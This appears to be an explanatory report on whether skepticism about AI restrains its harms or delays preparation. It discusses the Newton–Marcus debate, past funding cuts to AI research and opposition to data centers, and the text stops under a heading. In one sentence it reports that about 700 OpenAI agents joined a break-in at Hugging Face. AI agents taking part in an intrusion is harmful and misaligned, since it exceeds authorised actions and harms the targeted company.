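# Does Skepticism About AI Slow Its Harms or Leave Societies Unprepared?

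## The dispute and the kinds of doubt it concerns

The term "AI skepticism" loosely covers doubts that artificial intelligence can do what its makers promise, that it will earn back what it costs, and that it could do great harm. Scientists, journalists and investors have voiced all of these doubts since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People also disagree about the effects of this skepticism. Some argue that it slows AI and so reduces the harm AI does, while others argue that it delays preparation and so increases the harm.

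### Two causal claims

Each claim depends on several steps and fails if any one of them does. For doubt to reduce harm, it must reach somebody who funds, builds, buys or regulates AI. That person must then spend less or forbid more, AI must develop or spread more slowly as a result, and the slower pace must prevent some harm. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and probably the best-known doubter, described the early steps in a CNBC interview, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become 'WeWork Of AI'*. He said that smaller companies that rent out computing power for AI depend on outside financing, which is getting more expensive, and that if people lose faith in the technology, the chipmaker Nvidia will suffer too.

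Not every critic believes that skepticism reduces AI's harms by slowing its adoption. Anil Dash, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, accepts the substance of nearly every common critique of AI, but thinks that the contest to phrase them scathingly has "done zero to slow down adoption". He points out that chatbots top the app stores, which is some evidence of how consumers behave but very little evidence of how lenders or legislators do.

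Doubt about AI increases harm only if it leads a minister, an employer or a voter to put off a step that would have helped, and the AI arrives anyway. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy argued early and bluntly that misplaced doubt keeps resources away from making AI safe, much as denial of climate change delayed governments. The analogy is weaker than it looks because, as Yampolskiy grants, the evidence of danger from future superintelligent systems (systems far more able than people) is less strong, since nobody can test systems that do not yet exist.

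In this report, restraint means any slowing of the development or use of AI. Preparation means any step taken before a change arrives that reduces its harm or increases its benefit. A single measure can be both. For example, a rule requiring companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing a system delays the release and gives the regulator time to learn about the system.

Both claims can be true at once. Let *T* be the year in which some dangerous kind of AI arrives, *S* the year in which a government starts to prepare, and *L* the number of years the preparation takes. The government is ready in time if *S* + *L* is no later than *T*, so its margin is *T* − *S* − *L*. Suppose doubt delays *T* by *r* years and *S* by *d* years. The first claim requires *r* to be above zero and the second requires *d* to be above zero, which can both hold at once. The margin then changes by *r* −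 *d* years.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a treaty takes ten years to prepare. If talks open in 2027 and the AI arrives in 2038, the treaty is ready a year early. If doubt delays the AI by two years and the talks by five, the treaty is two years late, even though doubt slowed AI. The same article can cause both delays, by leading an investor to hold back money and a minister to put off talks. This calculation applies to harms that begin when AI crosses a threshold. Slower spread reduces fraud that grows with every new user, whether or not anybody has prepared.

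### Four attitudes under one word

The word "skeptic" makes the question harder to test because it covers at least four attitudes, which have different consequences. Prospect's autumn 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* discusses the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that when news outlets decide who counts as an expert, they believe people in the industry too readily and put critics in a "sceptics box".

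Capability skepticism is doubt that present methods will produce transformative AI, or produce it soon. Transformative AI is AI that would change economies and societies about as much as the industrial revolution did. The more familiar term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any mental task a person can, but writers use it loosely. In *The AI backlash backlash* (2025), the journalist Max Read complained that AGI can mean anything from a superintelligence to software that does office email. He also pointed to a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that ties the term to about $100 billion in profits.

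Marcus is the obvious capability skeptic. He criticizes large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he thinks generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argues that language models will probably never deliver the promised revolution, but that AGI could. By November 2026 his complaint had shifted somewhat. In an interview discussed in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he said that companies had, without admitting it, stopped relying on bigger models alone and begun surrounding them with conventional programming, which he has long recommended.

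Commercial skepticism is doubt that AI will earn back what companies spend on it, popularly expressed as the claim that the boom is a bubble. The journalist Ed Zitron is a prominent commercial skeptic. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu classifies one of Zitron's talks from November 2024 as a forecast that Meta, Google and Microsoft are dying. Marcus shares much of the commercial doubt, but commercial doubt and doubt about AI's abilities do not imply each other. A technology can transform an economy and still ruin its early investors, and a technology with modest abilities can make money.

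Risk skepticism is doubt that even very capable AI would be dangerous. The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended it at length, and Scott Alexander responds to him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In Alexander's account, Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker holds that any intelligent system solves some problems and fails at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass humans. That reply works only if progress continues, which capability skeptics dispute.

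So disputes about whether AI is dangerous are often disputes about what it can do. Yampolskiy's list of objections to AI risk also mixes the two. It includes the claims that superintelligence is "too far" off and that there is "no obvious path" to it from current AI, along with the claim that a superintelligence would be benevolent. If superintelligence arrived next year, only the objection about benevolence could still hold.

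Opposition to AI is the wish to stop or limit it, and people can hold it without doubting AI's power. Senator Bernie Sanders is the clearest example. In January 2025 the writer Nate Silver, whom Read quotes, complained that Sanders had mentioned AI on Twitter only once, in passing. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Sanders later spoke at length about existential risk, the danger that AI could end humanity, when he announced an AI bill. One of his advisers, Faiz Shakir, has accused established AI safety groups of being too close to the industry.

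The table lists the effects one would expect if each attitude spread. Nobody has measured these effects together, and several would work against each other.

| Attitude and holder | Expected effect on restraint | Expected effect on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability skepticism (Marcus) | Less money for ever larger models, but also less support for laws against extreme dangers | Less planning for transformative AI; closer checks on tools that may not work |
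| Commercial skepticism (Zitron) | More expensive financing, fewer data centers | Planning for a crash, perhaps at the expense of planning for lasting change |
| Risk skepticism (Pinker) | Little; one reason for slowing down disappears | Fewer safeguards, though planning for jobs and schools can continue |
| Opposition (Sanders) | Direct: limits, bans, refusal to use AI | Unclear; alarm can prompt safeguards, or the fight to stop AI can absorb the effort |

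### The exchange of December 2024

The argument took its present shape with *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an essay that the technology journalist Casey Newton published in Platformer just after returning from an AI conference in Berkeley. Mind Matters dates it to 5 December 2024. Newton divided critics of AI into two camps. He wrote that people outside the industry tend to think AI "is fake and sucks", while people who work on it or study it closely tend to think it is "real and dangerous". He placed himself in the second camp.

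Newton's account of the first camp combines several doubts. He wrote that its members believe language models cannot reach superintelligence, that returns from adding data and computing power are shrinking, that these limits are permanent, and that Silicon Valley will therefore probably never recoup its investment. The first three are doubts about capability, and the last is a commercial doubt that follows from them. Newton countered with ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and about a quarter of a trillion dollars in planned spending for the following year. The spending shows that executives believed in AI, but not that they were right, and Newton conceded that investors sometimes get whole sectors wrong.

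Newton's more serious charge was that doubters focus on what AI does badly while engineers extend what it can do, and so miss the harm. He cited Amazon's chief security officer, who had seen attempted attacks rise from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months, though Newton gave no estimate of how many involved AI. He feared that people who expect the AI industry to collapse take comfort in that and stop paying attention, a charge that essays on "AI denial" repeated in 2025 and 2026. He ended by accepting that people may wish for progress to stall, but asked all sides to plan for it to continue. That ending contains both causal claims, that a slowdown would give everyone more time to adapt and that counting on one wastes time.

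Newton had named Gary Marcus as the source of the first camp's ideas, and Marcus replied almost at once in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He protested that he had always said AGI would come, only not soon. He called the two camps a false dichotomy because a stupid machine can still be dangerous. A system with no grasp of facts still produces propaganda, and armies may use an unreliable one to pick targets. A person can doubt that bigger language models lead to AGI, doubt the business behind them, and still think the tools are already dangerous. Marcus agreed with Newton about the need to prepare. He wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns would justify starting immediately, since a global treaty tends to take a decade.

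That answers the charge that Marcus himself is complacent, but it is a weaker answer to what Newton alleged. Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly," but argued that Marcus's arguments lend academic credentials to people who do. Marcus objected that this held him responsible for the errors of unnamed and hypothetical readers. The disagreement is about those readers, but neither man identified any, such as a ministry or employer that had shelved a plan because of Marcus or made one on his advice.

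Read found the same gap in the essays that followed Newton's. Silver seemed to be answering two tweets, and Ezra Klein, a columnist at the *New York Times*, addressed nobody in particular. Klein also gave a different reason for the lack of preparation, which is that nobody is sure what preparing would mean. If he is right, a government with no skeptics could be just as unprepared.

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, objected to the division itself. Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* sorts the doubters by what they study and what they fear. Willison (2024) counted at least nine groups. They include cognitive scientists who think language models are weak at reasoning, linguists, defenders of art and literature, teachers, scholars of technology and oppression, "neo-Luddite" commentators such as Zitron, critics of predictions of doom, people who probe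 the models' technical limits, and Marcus, who has a group of his own. Riley asked whether the members of each group except Marcus's think AI is fake or worthless. He answered "kind of" for the neo-Luddites and no for the others.

Riley's groups do not correspond to the four attitudes. His neo-Luddites combine commercial skepticism with opposition. The scholars around the computer scientist Timnit Gebru oppose much of what companies do with AI because they take AI's power seriously. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton doubt that AI will kill everyone and, in Riley's summary, want governments to gather evidence and pass regulations. They combine risk skepticism about extinction with preparation for more ordinary harms.

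In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Dave Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, made the positive case for doubt. He argued that new technologies can fail society in two ways. Some work as intended but have unexpected results at scale, while others spread into important institutions with their flaws unfixed. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that locates gunfire for the police. Early coverage in 2012 debated privacy and assumed that the system worked. In 2024, after police departments had spent millions on it, an audit found that it wasted New York officers' time. A skeptical buyer would have tested the product first, so doubt would have been a form of preparation.

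Karpf added a case in which believing a prediction would have done harm. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, predicting that AI would replace them within five years. A country that had prepared by following this advice would have ended up short of doctors. Karpf also calls executives' grand forecasts "load-bearing predictions" because they bring in money and talent, and nobody has to return the money if the forecasts fail. If that is correct, doubt restrains AI by reducing the money and talent these forecasts attract. Karpf doesn't estimate how much money they bring in.

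Marcus drew a related conclusion in his second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, writing that any defense against superintelligence has to begin with a realistic view of how much time is left. On this view, accurate doubt improves preparation because it helps people judge which measures can wait. Inaccurate doubt would worsen it, so the argument depends on the accuracy of the doubters' forecasts, whose record is a separate question.

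### Doubters who want rules

Marcus's politics are the clearest evidence that capability skepticism does not entail inaction. At a Senate hearing in 2023, he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both urged politicians to consider regulation. In slides for the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, Marcus proposed a national agency in every country, an international agency above them, government-backed audits, and approval before wide release, modeled on the FDA's approval of drugs. He continued to support regulation as the systems improved. In the autumn of 2026 he was still arguing that the industry could not police itself, according to the headline of PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). Nora Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reported that he also considered White House safety frameworks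 insufficient.

The computer scientist Cal Newport is another example. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote in September 2026 that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models will not get there. He still called for intervention against OpenAI and Anthropic because, he argued, their pursuit of it makes them reckless. His doubt even makes restraint easier to accept. If language models are one branch of AI among many, society loses little by slowing the companies that bet everything on them, whereas somebody who expects those models to cure diseases would see a delay as a much greater loss.

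Still, an audience can remember only part of what a skeptic says. A legislator may remember that Marcus thinks language models are overrated and forget that he wants a treaty. The claim that skepticism leaves societies unprepared depends on what listeners take from skeptics.

By late 2026, the dispute was no longer remote. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. When it was released in March, the best AI score was 0.50%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 OpenAI agents, programs that act on their own through other software, had joined a break-in at the AI company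 Hugging Face that July.

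## How doubt about AI can cut investment and research

A new technology needs money before anyone can show that it works. A laboratory describes what its machine will do, and the funders and young researchers who believe it supply money and labor. The results they produce make the laboratory's next promise easier to believe. Doubt can stop this cycle at the start, when a skeptical funder holds back or a skeptical student picks another field.

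The study of this loop is called *the sociology of expectations in science and technology*, which is also the title of an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006). In this literature, a promise that enough people accept becomes a requirement that engineers plan their work around and rivals feel they must match. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when its practical value is unproven but somebody has to keep investing. If they are right, doubt should do the most damage to technologies not yet on the market. Harro van Lente's *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* adds that people anticipate the future in many informal ways as well as in official forecasting exercises, so a newspaper column might matter too, not only a commissioned report.

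The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, considers expectations "fundamentally decisive" for a technology's fortunes, but it also finds that early hype often far exceeds what follows. Poor results alone can both drive funders away and make experts doubtful. Anyone who blames a funding cut on skeptics therefore has to show that the money would otherwise have continued.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, apply the idea to AGI. They start from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because the winner had so much to gain. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. Admitting how uncertain the prediction is would give governments and companies some room to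 choose. This is an argument about incentives, with no measurement behind it. It also implies that doubt has to reach most of the field at once to slow AI, because one company dropping out changes little and a race goes on as long as two competitors believe in it.

### Machine translation, 1966

By the mid-1960s, American government agencies had funded research on computer translation, mostly from Russian, for about a decade. In April 1964 their joint committee appointed a panel of experts, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In November 1966 the panel reported that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

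Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, reviewed the panel's reasoning. The panel decided that only practical use could justify machine translation research, then asked whether the government needed the machines. It found more translators than work. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. People had to correct the machines' output, and documents took 109 days through the air force's system, compared with at least 65 through outside contractors.

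The panel put past spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million, since the panel's total included conferences, its own costs, unrelated linguistics and a good deal of computer equipment. By either estimate, the field received no more than about $2 million a year from a few agencies, which made it very easy to stop. Hutchins writes in his 1996 article that substantial American funding disappeared for some twenty years, but in *Machine Translation*, a concise history of the field, he writes that most funding ended for a decade and research revived in the 1980s. He gives no yearly budgets in the article, so the cut cannot be expressed as a percentage. The damage to the field's reputation may have mattered as much as the lost money. Hutchins writes that for years researchers kept quiet about an interest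 in machine translation, which is what one would expect if doubt drives away talent.

Poor results had begun to reduce funding for machine translation before the panel's 1966 report, which probably turned a decline into a long absence. The sponsors had appointed the panel because they were already uneasy about slow progress. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown University, whose system the panel criticized by name, had received no funding since 1963. Other projects outlasted the report, with Wayne State University continuing until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Two of the panel's members had worked on machine translation and given up on it. Hutchins faults the panel for ignoring commercial users and languages other than Russian, but still thinks it was right about the quality of the translations. The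 absence was also partly American, because work continued in Europe and Japan.

### Neural networks, 1969

Today's language models descend from neural networks, systems that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Frank Rosenblatt built an early kind, the perceptron. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines cannot do. They showed, for example, that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections has trouble detecting whether a figure is all in one piece. The usual account is that the book ended research in the field. Minsky encouraged that account, boasting in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

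Marvin Denicoff, who had funded AI at the US Office of Naval Research, remembered it differently. In an interview for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), he said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. The Office gave grants of $40,000 or $50,000. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's funder of ambitious technology, could give millions, but it had already chosen symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Two other groups, one at the research institute SRI and one under Bernard Widrow, had also abandoned neural networks by then.

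A colleague recalled in 1971 that Rosenblatt's grants had once come to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and had "melted like summer snow". He blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the 1970 military budget that required research to have direct military relevance. Growth in American science funding had already slowed from about 1965. Digital computers were also displacing the analog hardware that perceptrons used, and nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. Yovits, a former official at the Office of Naval Research, doubted that Rosenblatt could have used a bigger grant, since the chips for a large machine did not exist. A reader commenting on LessWrong's *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly guesses that neural networks twenty years earlier would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

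On Olazaran's account, Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* closed the debate over neural networks. Its proofs concerned single-layer machines, as Rosenblatt's ally David Block pointed out in a 1970 review, but most of the field took them as a verdict on neural networks in general. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident the next year. A few researchers carried on through the 1970s, with Europe relatively strong, but the approach returned to the center of AI only in the 1980s. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argued that the official story, in which the book proved neural networks hopeless, grew out of the rise of symbolic AI and helped to legitimize it. Papert later mocked the "fairytale resonances" of the standard history in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*.

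If Olazaran is right, this was a dispute about which kind of AI to build, and AI as a whole did not obviously slow down. An investor persuaded by Marcus's criticism of language models might likewise stay in AI and put the same money into the hybrid systems he recommends, or might leave AI.

### Britain, 1973

The third case looks most like a verdict on the whole field. The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI. He delivered his survey in 1972 after 39 working days, and the council published it in 1973 as the *Lighthill Report*, with comments from four researchers. Lighthill approved of automation for industry and of computer models of the brain. He thought much less of the work in between, which included general-purpose robots. In one area of automation, the proving of mathematical theorems, he blamed disappointing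 results on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast that more computing power hardly helps.

Olazaran reports that funding cuts followed in Britain, mainly in robotics, and then in American robotics, including SRI's mobile robot Shakey. The size of the cuts is less clear than their direction. By October 1982, a review for the council was recommending a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh, Britain's leading center for AI. Japan had by then announced a ten-year, $850 million computing project centered on AI, and the British and American governments hurried out programs of their own. The money came back because of a rival's expectations for AI, which is close to the mechanism that Fisher and Severini fear.

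Lighthill's independence is open to question. Agar (2020) showed in *What is science for?* that the council had steered the inquiry in advance, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost. Lighthill had also held throughout his career that the best research is tied to practical problems, so he was unlikely to favor pure AI research. Other Edinburgh departments, which had heavy teaching loads, resented the AI group for doing mostly research and attracting too much publicity. Lighthill later claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by sidelining its combative leader, Donald Michie. Michie spent years complaining that Lighthill was unqualified and had rushed the work.

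In all three episodes, a few public officials controlled most of the money and already had reasons to stop spending it. Expert doubt gave them a reason they could defend in public and made the decision harder to reverse. This effect was narrower than the popular histories suggest, and it depended on concentrated public funding, which AI no longer relies on.

### Spending in the face of doubt

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to raise their combined capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026, much of it for AI data centers (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The plans grew while Marcus, Zitron and many others were calling the boom a bubble, and while forecasts of its imminent collapse kept failing. William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles, told Deccan Herald in early 2026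 that he could not remember a boom with "such active hostility to it".

This rules out the claim that widespread commercial skepticism is enough to stop investment, but it doesn't show that skepticism had no effect. Without it, the companies might have planned to spend $900 billion, and there is no way to check. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, complained that critics were "scaring people from making the investments in AI". Nvidia itself showed little sign of this, since it was then the most valuable company in the world, at $4.5 trillion.

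Customers may respond to doubt more than investors do, though investors would have to notice if sales stalled for long enough. In the last quarter of 2025, 38% of employees told the pollster Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, about the same share as in the quarter before. In a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on their productivity or employment. Deccan Herald reported both figures, but neither shows that doubt was the cause, since managers may have tried the tools and found them useless.

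Huang blamed people who describe AI as a danger to humanity. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, who wants the bubble to burst soon, believes nearly the opposite. In an interview with Salon in June 2026, he argued that critics who treat AI as uniquely immoral "elevate AI to the status of an extraordinary technology", which is what investors are paying for. On his view, alarm about AI's power attracts investment, and only doubt about its usefulness reduces it. The record of spending fits Doctorow's view better, at least where investors are concerned. Huang also feared that alarm leads to regulation, and he could still be right about that, since it depends on legislators. Belief in AI has also hurt some companies' share prices. In January 2026, an index of North American software companies fell 15% on fears that AI would replace their products.

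Doubt about AI can have little visible effect on investment, one reason being that investors need only a small chance of success if the prize is large. Suppose a company expects to earn ten times its outlay if powerful AI arrives and nothing otherwise. It should invest whenever it puts the probability above 10%. If skeptics lower its estimate from 50% to 20%, it should still invest the same amount, but if they lower it from 12% to 8%, it should cancel the whole investment. Real budgets are less all-or-nothing, but the example gives a reason to expect doubt to have little effect for years and then cut investment sharply within a few months.

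Unlike a university laboratory in 1966, all four companies also have large older businesses in search, advertising, shopping or software, so they can keep spending for some time after outsiders lose faith. The smaller firms that Marcus pointed to rely on outside finance, so a loss of confidence would affect them first. Opponents who block data centers can also reduce this spending, without having to persuade any investor.

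### How long a cut would delay AI

Suppose doubt does remove some of the money. How much time would that cost? Let annual spending grow by a factor *g* each year, and let a single cut remove a fraction *f* of it, after which spending grows at the old rate. The delay *d* is the time spending needs to climb back to where it would have been:

(1 − *f*) × *g*^*d* = 1, so *d* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

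Growth from $410 billion to $725 billion gives *g* = 1.77. A 20% cut, or $145 billion, then gives *d* = 0.223/0.571, or about 0.39 years, less than five months. The result depends heavily on growth, as the table shows.

| Yearly growth in spending | Delay from a 20% cut | Delay from a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.39 years | 1.2 years |
| 30% | 0.85 years | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 2.3 years | 7.3 years |

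Spending growth of 77% a year cannot last, because five more years of it would bring the four companies' spending to about $12.6 trillion a year. As growth slows, a cut of the same proportion causes a longer delay, so skeptics who fail to change budgets during a boom could have more influence later.

The formula's largest omission is a crash that changes *g* itself. If spending grows by 20% a year for three years after a scare, and growth then returns to 77%, those three years produce only about as much growth as one year at the faster rate. The delay is therefore about two years, even without an initial cut in spending. If spending stays flat for those three years, the delay is three years. If growth never recovers, the gap widens without limit. AI has been through something like this. According to Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, attendance at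 AI conferences slumped after the 1980s boom and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Attendance is a rough measure of talent, and a field can advance with fewer people at its conferences, but that recovery took two decades, far longer than a delay of five months.

Other omissions make the formula overstate the delay. Data centers built before the cut keep running, so total computing power falls behind by less than new spending does. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. And a funding cut delays progress only where money is the constraint. If Yovits was right about the perceptron, a much larger grant in 1965 would have sped up progress very little.

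### Whether a delay prevents harm

For harms that grow with use, such as fraud, whether the cut reduces harm or postpones it is partly a matter of description. If harm rises in proportion to spending, the 20% cut leaves each year's harm 20% lower than it would have been for as long as growth continues, which also means that harm reaches any given level five months later. If AI use eventually levels off at a ceiling that the cut does not change, yearly harm ends up where it would have been anyway. People are still spared some harm before then, but the same delay applies to whatever good AI does.

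For harms that begin at a threshold, the relevant measure is the margin *T* − *S* − *L* set out earlier, and the 20% cut adds only 0.39 years, or just under five months, to *T*. A government four months from finishing a rule could use the extra time, but a six-month delay in preparing would more than cancel it. A crash that adds several years to *T* could make a real difference, provided governments don't take it as proof that they can stop preparing.

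The effect of a pause also depends on what continues during it. After 1966, machine translation advanced in Europe and Japan, so the American cut delayed the technology less worldwide than in the United States. Chips kept improving while neural networks were out of favor, and Olazaran lists cheaper, more parallel computing among the trends that helped neural networks revive. If AI spending paused today, researchers could likewise return to better hardware and quickly make up lost time. That would shorten the delay and make the progress after it more abrupt and harder to adapt to.

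Doctorow wants the bubble burst soon because of a different harm, the crash itself. He estimates that the bubble grew from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion in about a year, and he thinks the only thing worse would be a bubble of $2.8 trillion. He expects governments to respond to a crash with austerity, and he fears the political extremism that would follow. Earlier doubt could reduce this damage even if it didn't delay AI at all, because less money would be at stake when confidence failed. But that depends on whether the boom really is a bubble and whether doubters persuade investors to slow down gradually. A sudden loss of faith would bring on the crash, which Doctorow expects to be horrible whenever it comes.

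## How public opposition slows AI, and how far

Opponents of a data center can stop it without persuading its investors, because the company needs permits from local officials. On 14 July 2026, about 50 people came to city hall in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, as the plan commission considered a twelve-month ban on permits for data centers larger than 10,000 square feet. According to WUWM's *Data Center Debate* (2026), residents supported the ban or asked for a longer one, and talked about water, wildlife and utility bills. Nobody had proposed a data center in Sheboygan, but one was being built 30 miles south in Port Washington, despite objections from many people there.

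Doubt about AI's abilities has little to do with a fight over a data center, which uses the same amount of water whether its models work well or badly. Opposition could therefore restrain AI even if skepticism does nothing, so evidence that opposition works is not evidence that skepticism does.

### What the polls measure

Pew Research Center, Gallup and Marquette Law School all polled Americans on AI or data centers in 2026. McClain and Park (2026) published Pew's results in August in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives the exact question wording and a margin of error of 1.8 points. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports Gallup's first polling on the subject. *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026) covers only Wisconsin, with a margin of error of 4 points.

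| Poll | Respondents | Question, in brief | Answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally | Worry |
| McClain and Park | The same | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over 20 years? | 71% fewer, 5% more, 10% not much difference | Expected effects |
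| Gallup | US adults, 2–18 March | Do you favor or oppose an AI data center in your area? | 71% oppose, 48% strongly | Opposition |
| Marquette Law School | 891 registered Wisconsin voters, 12–20 August | Do the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits? | 78% yes | Opposition |
| Marquette Law School | The same | Do you favor a ban on building data centers for at least a year? | 67% yes | Opposition |

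None of these questions measures doubt about what AI can do. Pew's question about jobs comes closest, because the 10% who expect little difference may include people who think AI is overrated. That group was 14% in 2024, and the share expecting fewer jobs has since grown from 64% to 71%. Americans seem to be taking AI's power more seriously, but they don't seem to like it any better.

General worry about AI also doesn't explain why the fights over data centers intensified when they did. In Pew's polls, concern rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since, although it kept rising among adults under 30. Opposition to data centers rose much later. In Wisconsin, the share of voters who thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 78% in August 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the October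 question mentioned that Microsoft had dropped a project after local opposition and the later ones did not. Nationally, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while opinions of AI's effect on the country did not change.

When Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned the effect on local life. AI itself came up mostly among the rest. But people may give practical reasons for a dislike that is partly about AI. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from a think tank that wants the centers built, reports a poll of 2,007 adults that varied what the data centers would be used for. For data centers that handle banking, video and photos, 42% favored building more and 24% were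 against. For data centers that train AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% against.

People also object to data centers outside their own communities. In a Maryland poll described in WMAR's *Maryland voters see higher electric bills, other downsides from data centers*, 78% of one group opposed new data centers anywhere in the state, and 77% of a separate group opposed one near their own community. If people objected only to having data centers nearby, the first figure should have been much lower.

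### From a public hearing to state law

Voters can dislike data centers without basing their vote on them. Only 5% in the August Marquette poll called data centers the issue that mattered most. Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, called this combination of dislike and low priority a "real paradox" in WXPR's *Wisconsin voters hate data centers* (2026). Low priority matters less at a planning meeting than in a statewide election, because a few dozen determined residents can fill the room.

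Some local governments now ban data centers before any developer applies to build one. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several such bans, including an 18-month ban in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, which cited its limited water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year ban after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Minnesota.

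State legislators have followed, though they have proposed more bills than they have passed. They filed over 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and members in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums. Maine's came within one House vote of passing. New York later imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind.

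Texas is the more surprising case, since the state had been welcoming developers. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a statewide pause on connecting data centers to the power grid. Developers can still buy land and put up buildings during such a pause, so the delay depends on how long the pause lasts, which projects it exempts, and whether the others would have been ready to connect before it ended.

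Politicians in Wisconsin have responded to opposition to data centers, but they may go no further than taxing them. Both candidates for governor praised data centers in late 2025, then came to support ending the sales tax exemption for the companies that build them during the campaign. The state's fiscal bureau estimated that, without the exemption, four large projects would owe about $1.5 billion in tax during construction and $369 million a year afterward. Isthmus' *The data center stalemate in the Wisconsin governor’s race* (2026), an opinion column, questions whether either man meant it, because the building unions and the main business lobby want the projects. Repeal would make data centers more expensive but would not forbid any.

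Data Center Watch found limited evidence in September that data centers consistently decide elections. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) nevertheless described the November midterms as "ruled by data center ballot measures". Seventeen such measures had advanced by September, on matters from zoning to noise. They let voters restrict data centers directly, without choosing a candidate on that issue alone.

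Some companies respond to opposition by withdrawing, as Amazon did from a project in Tucson after complaints about its water use. Others offer to cover the increase in residents' electricity bills. The industry also spends money on politics. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a campaign fund supporting pro-AI candidates, started with $140 million. Employees of the big AI companies have formed a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance, which raises small donations to campaign for more oversight.

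### How much construction opponents have stopped

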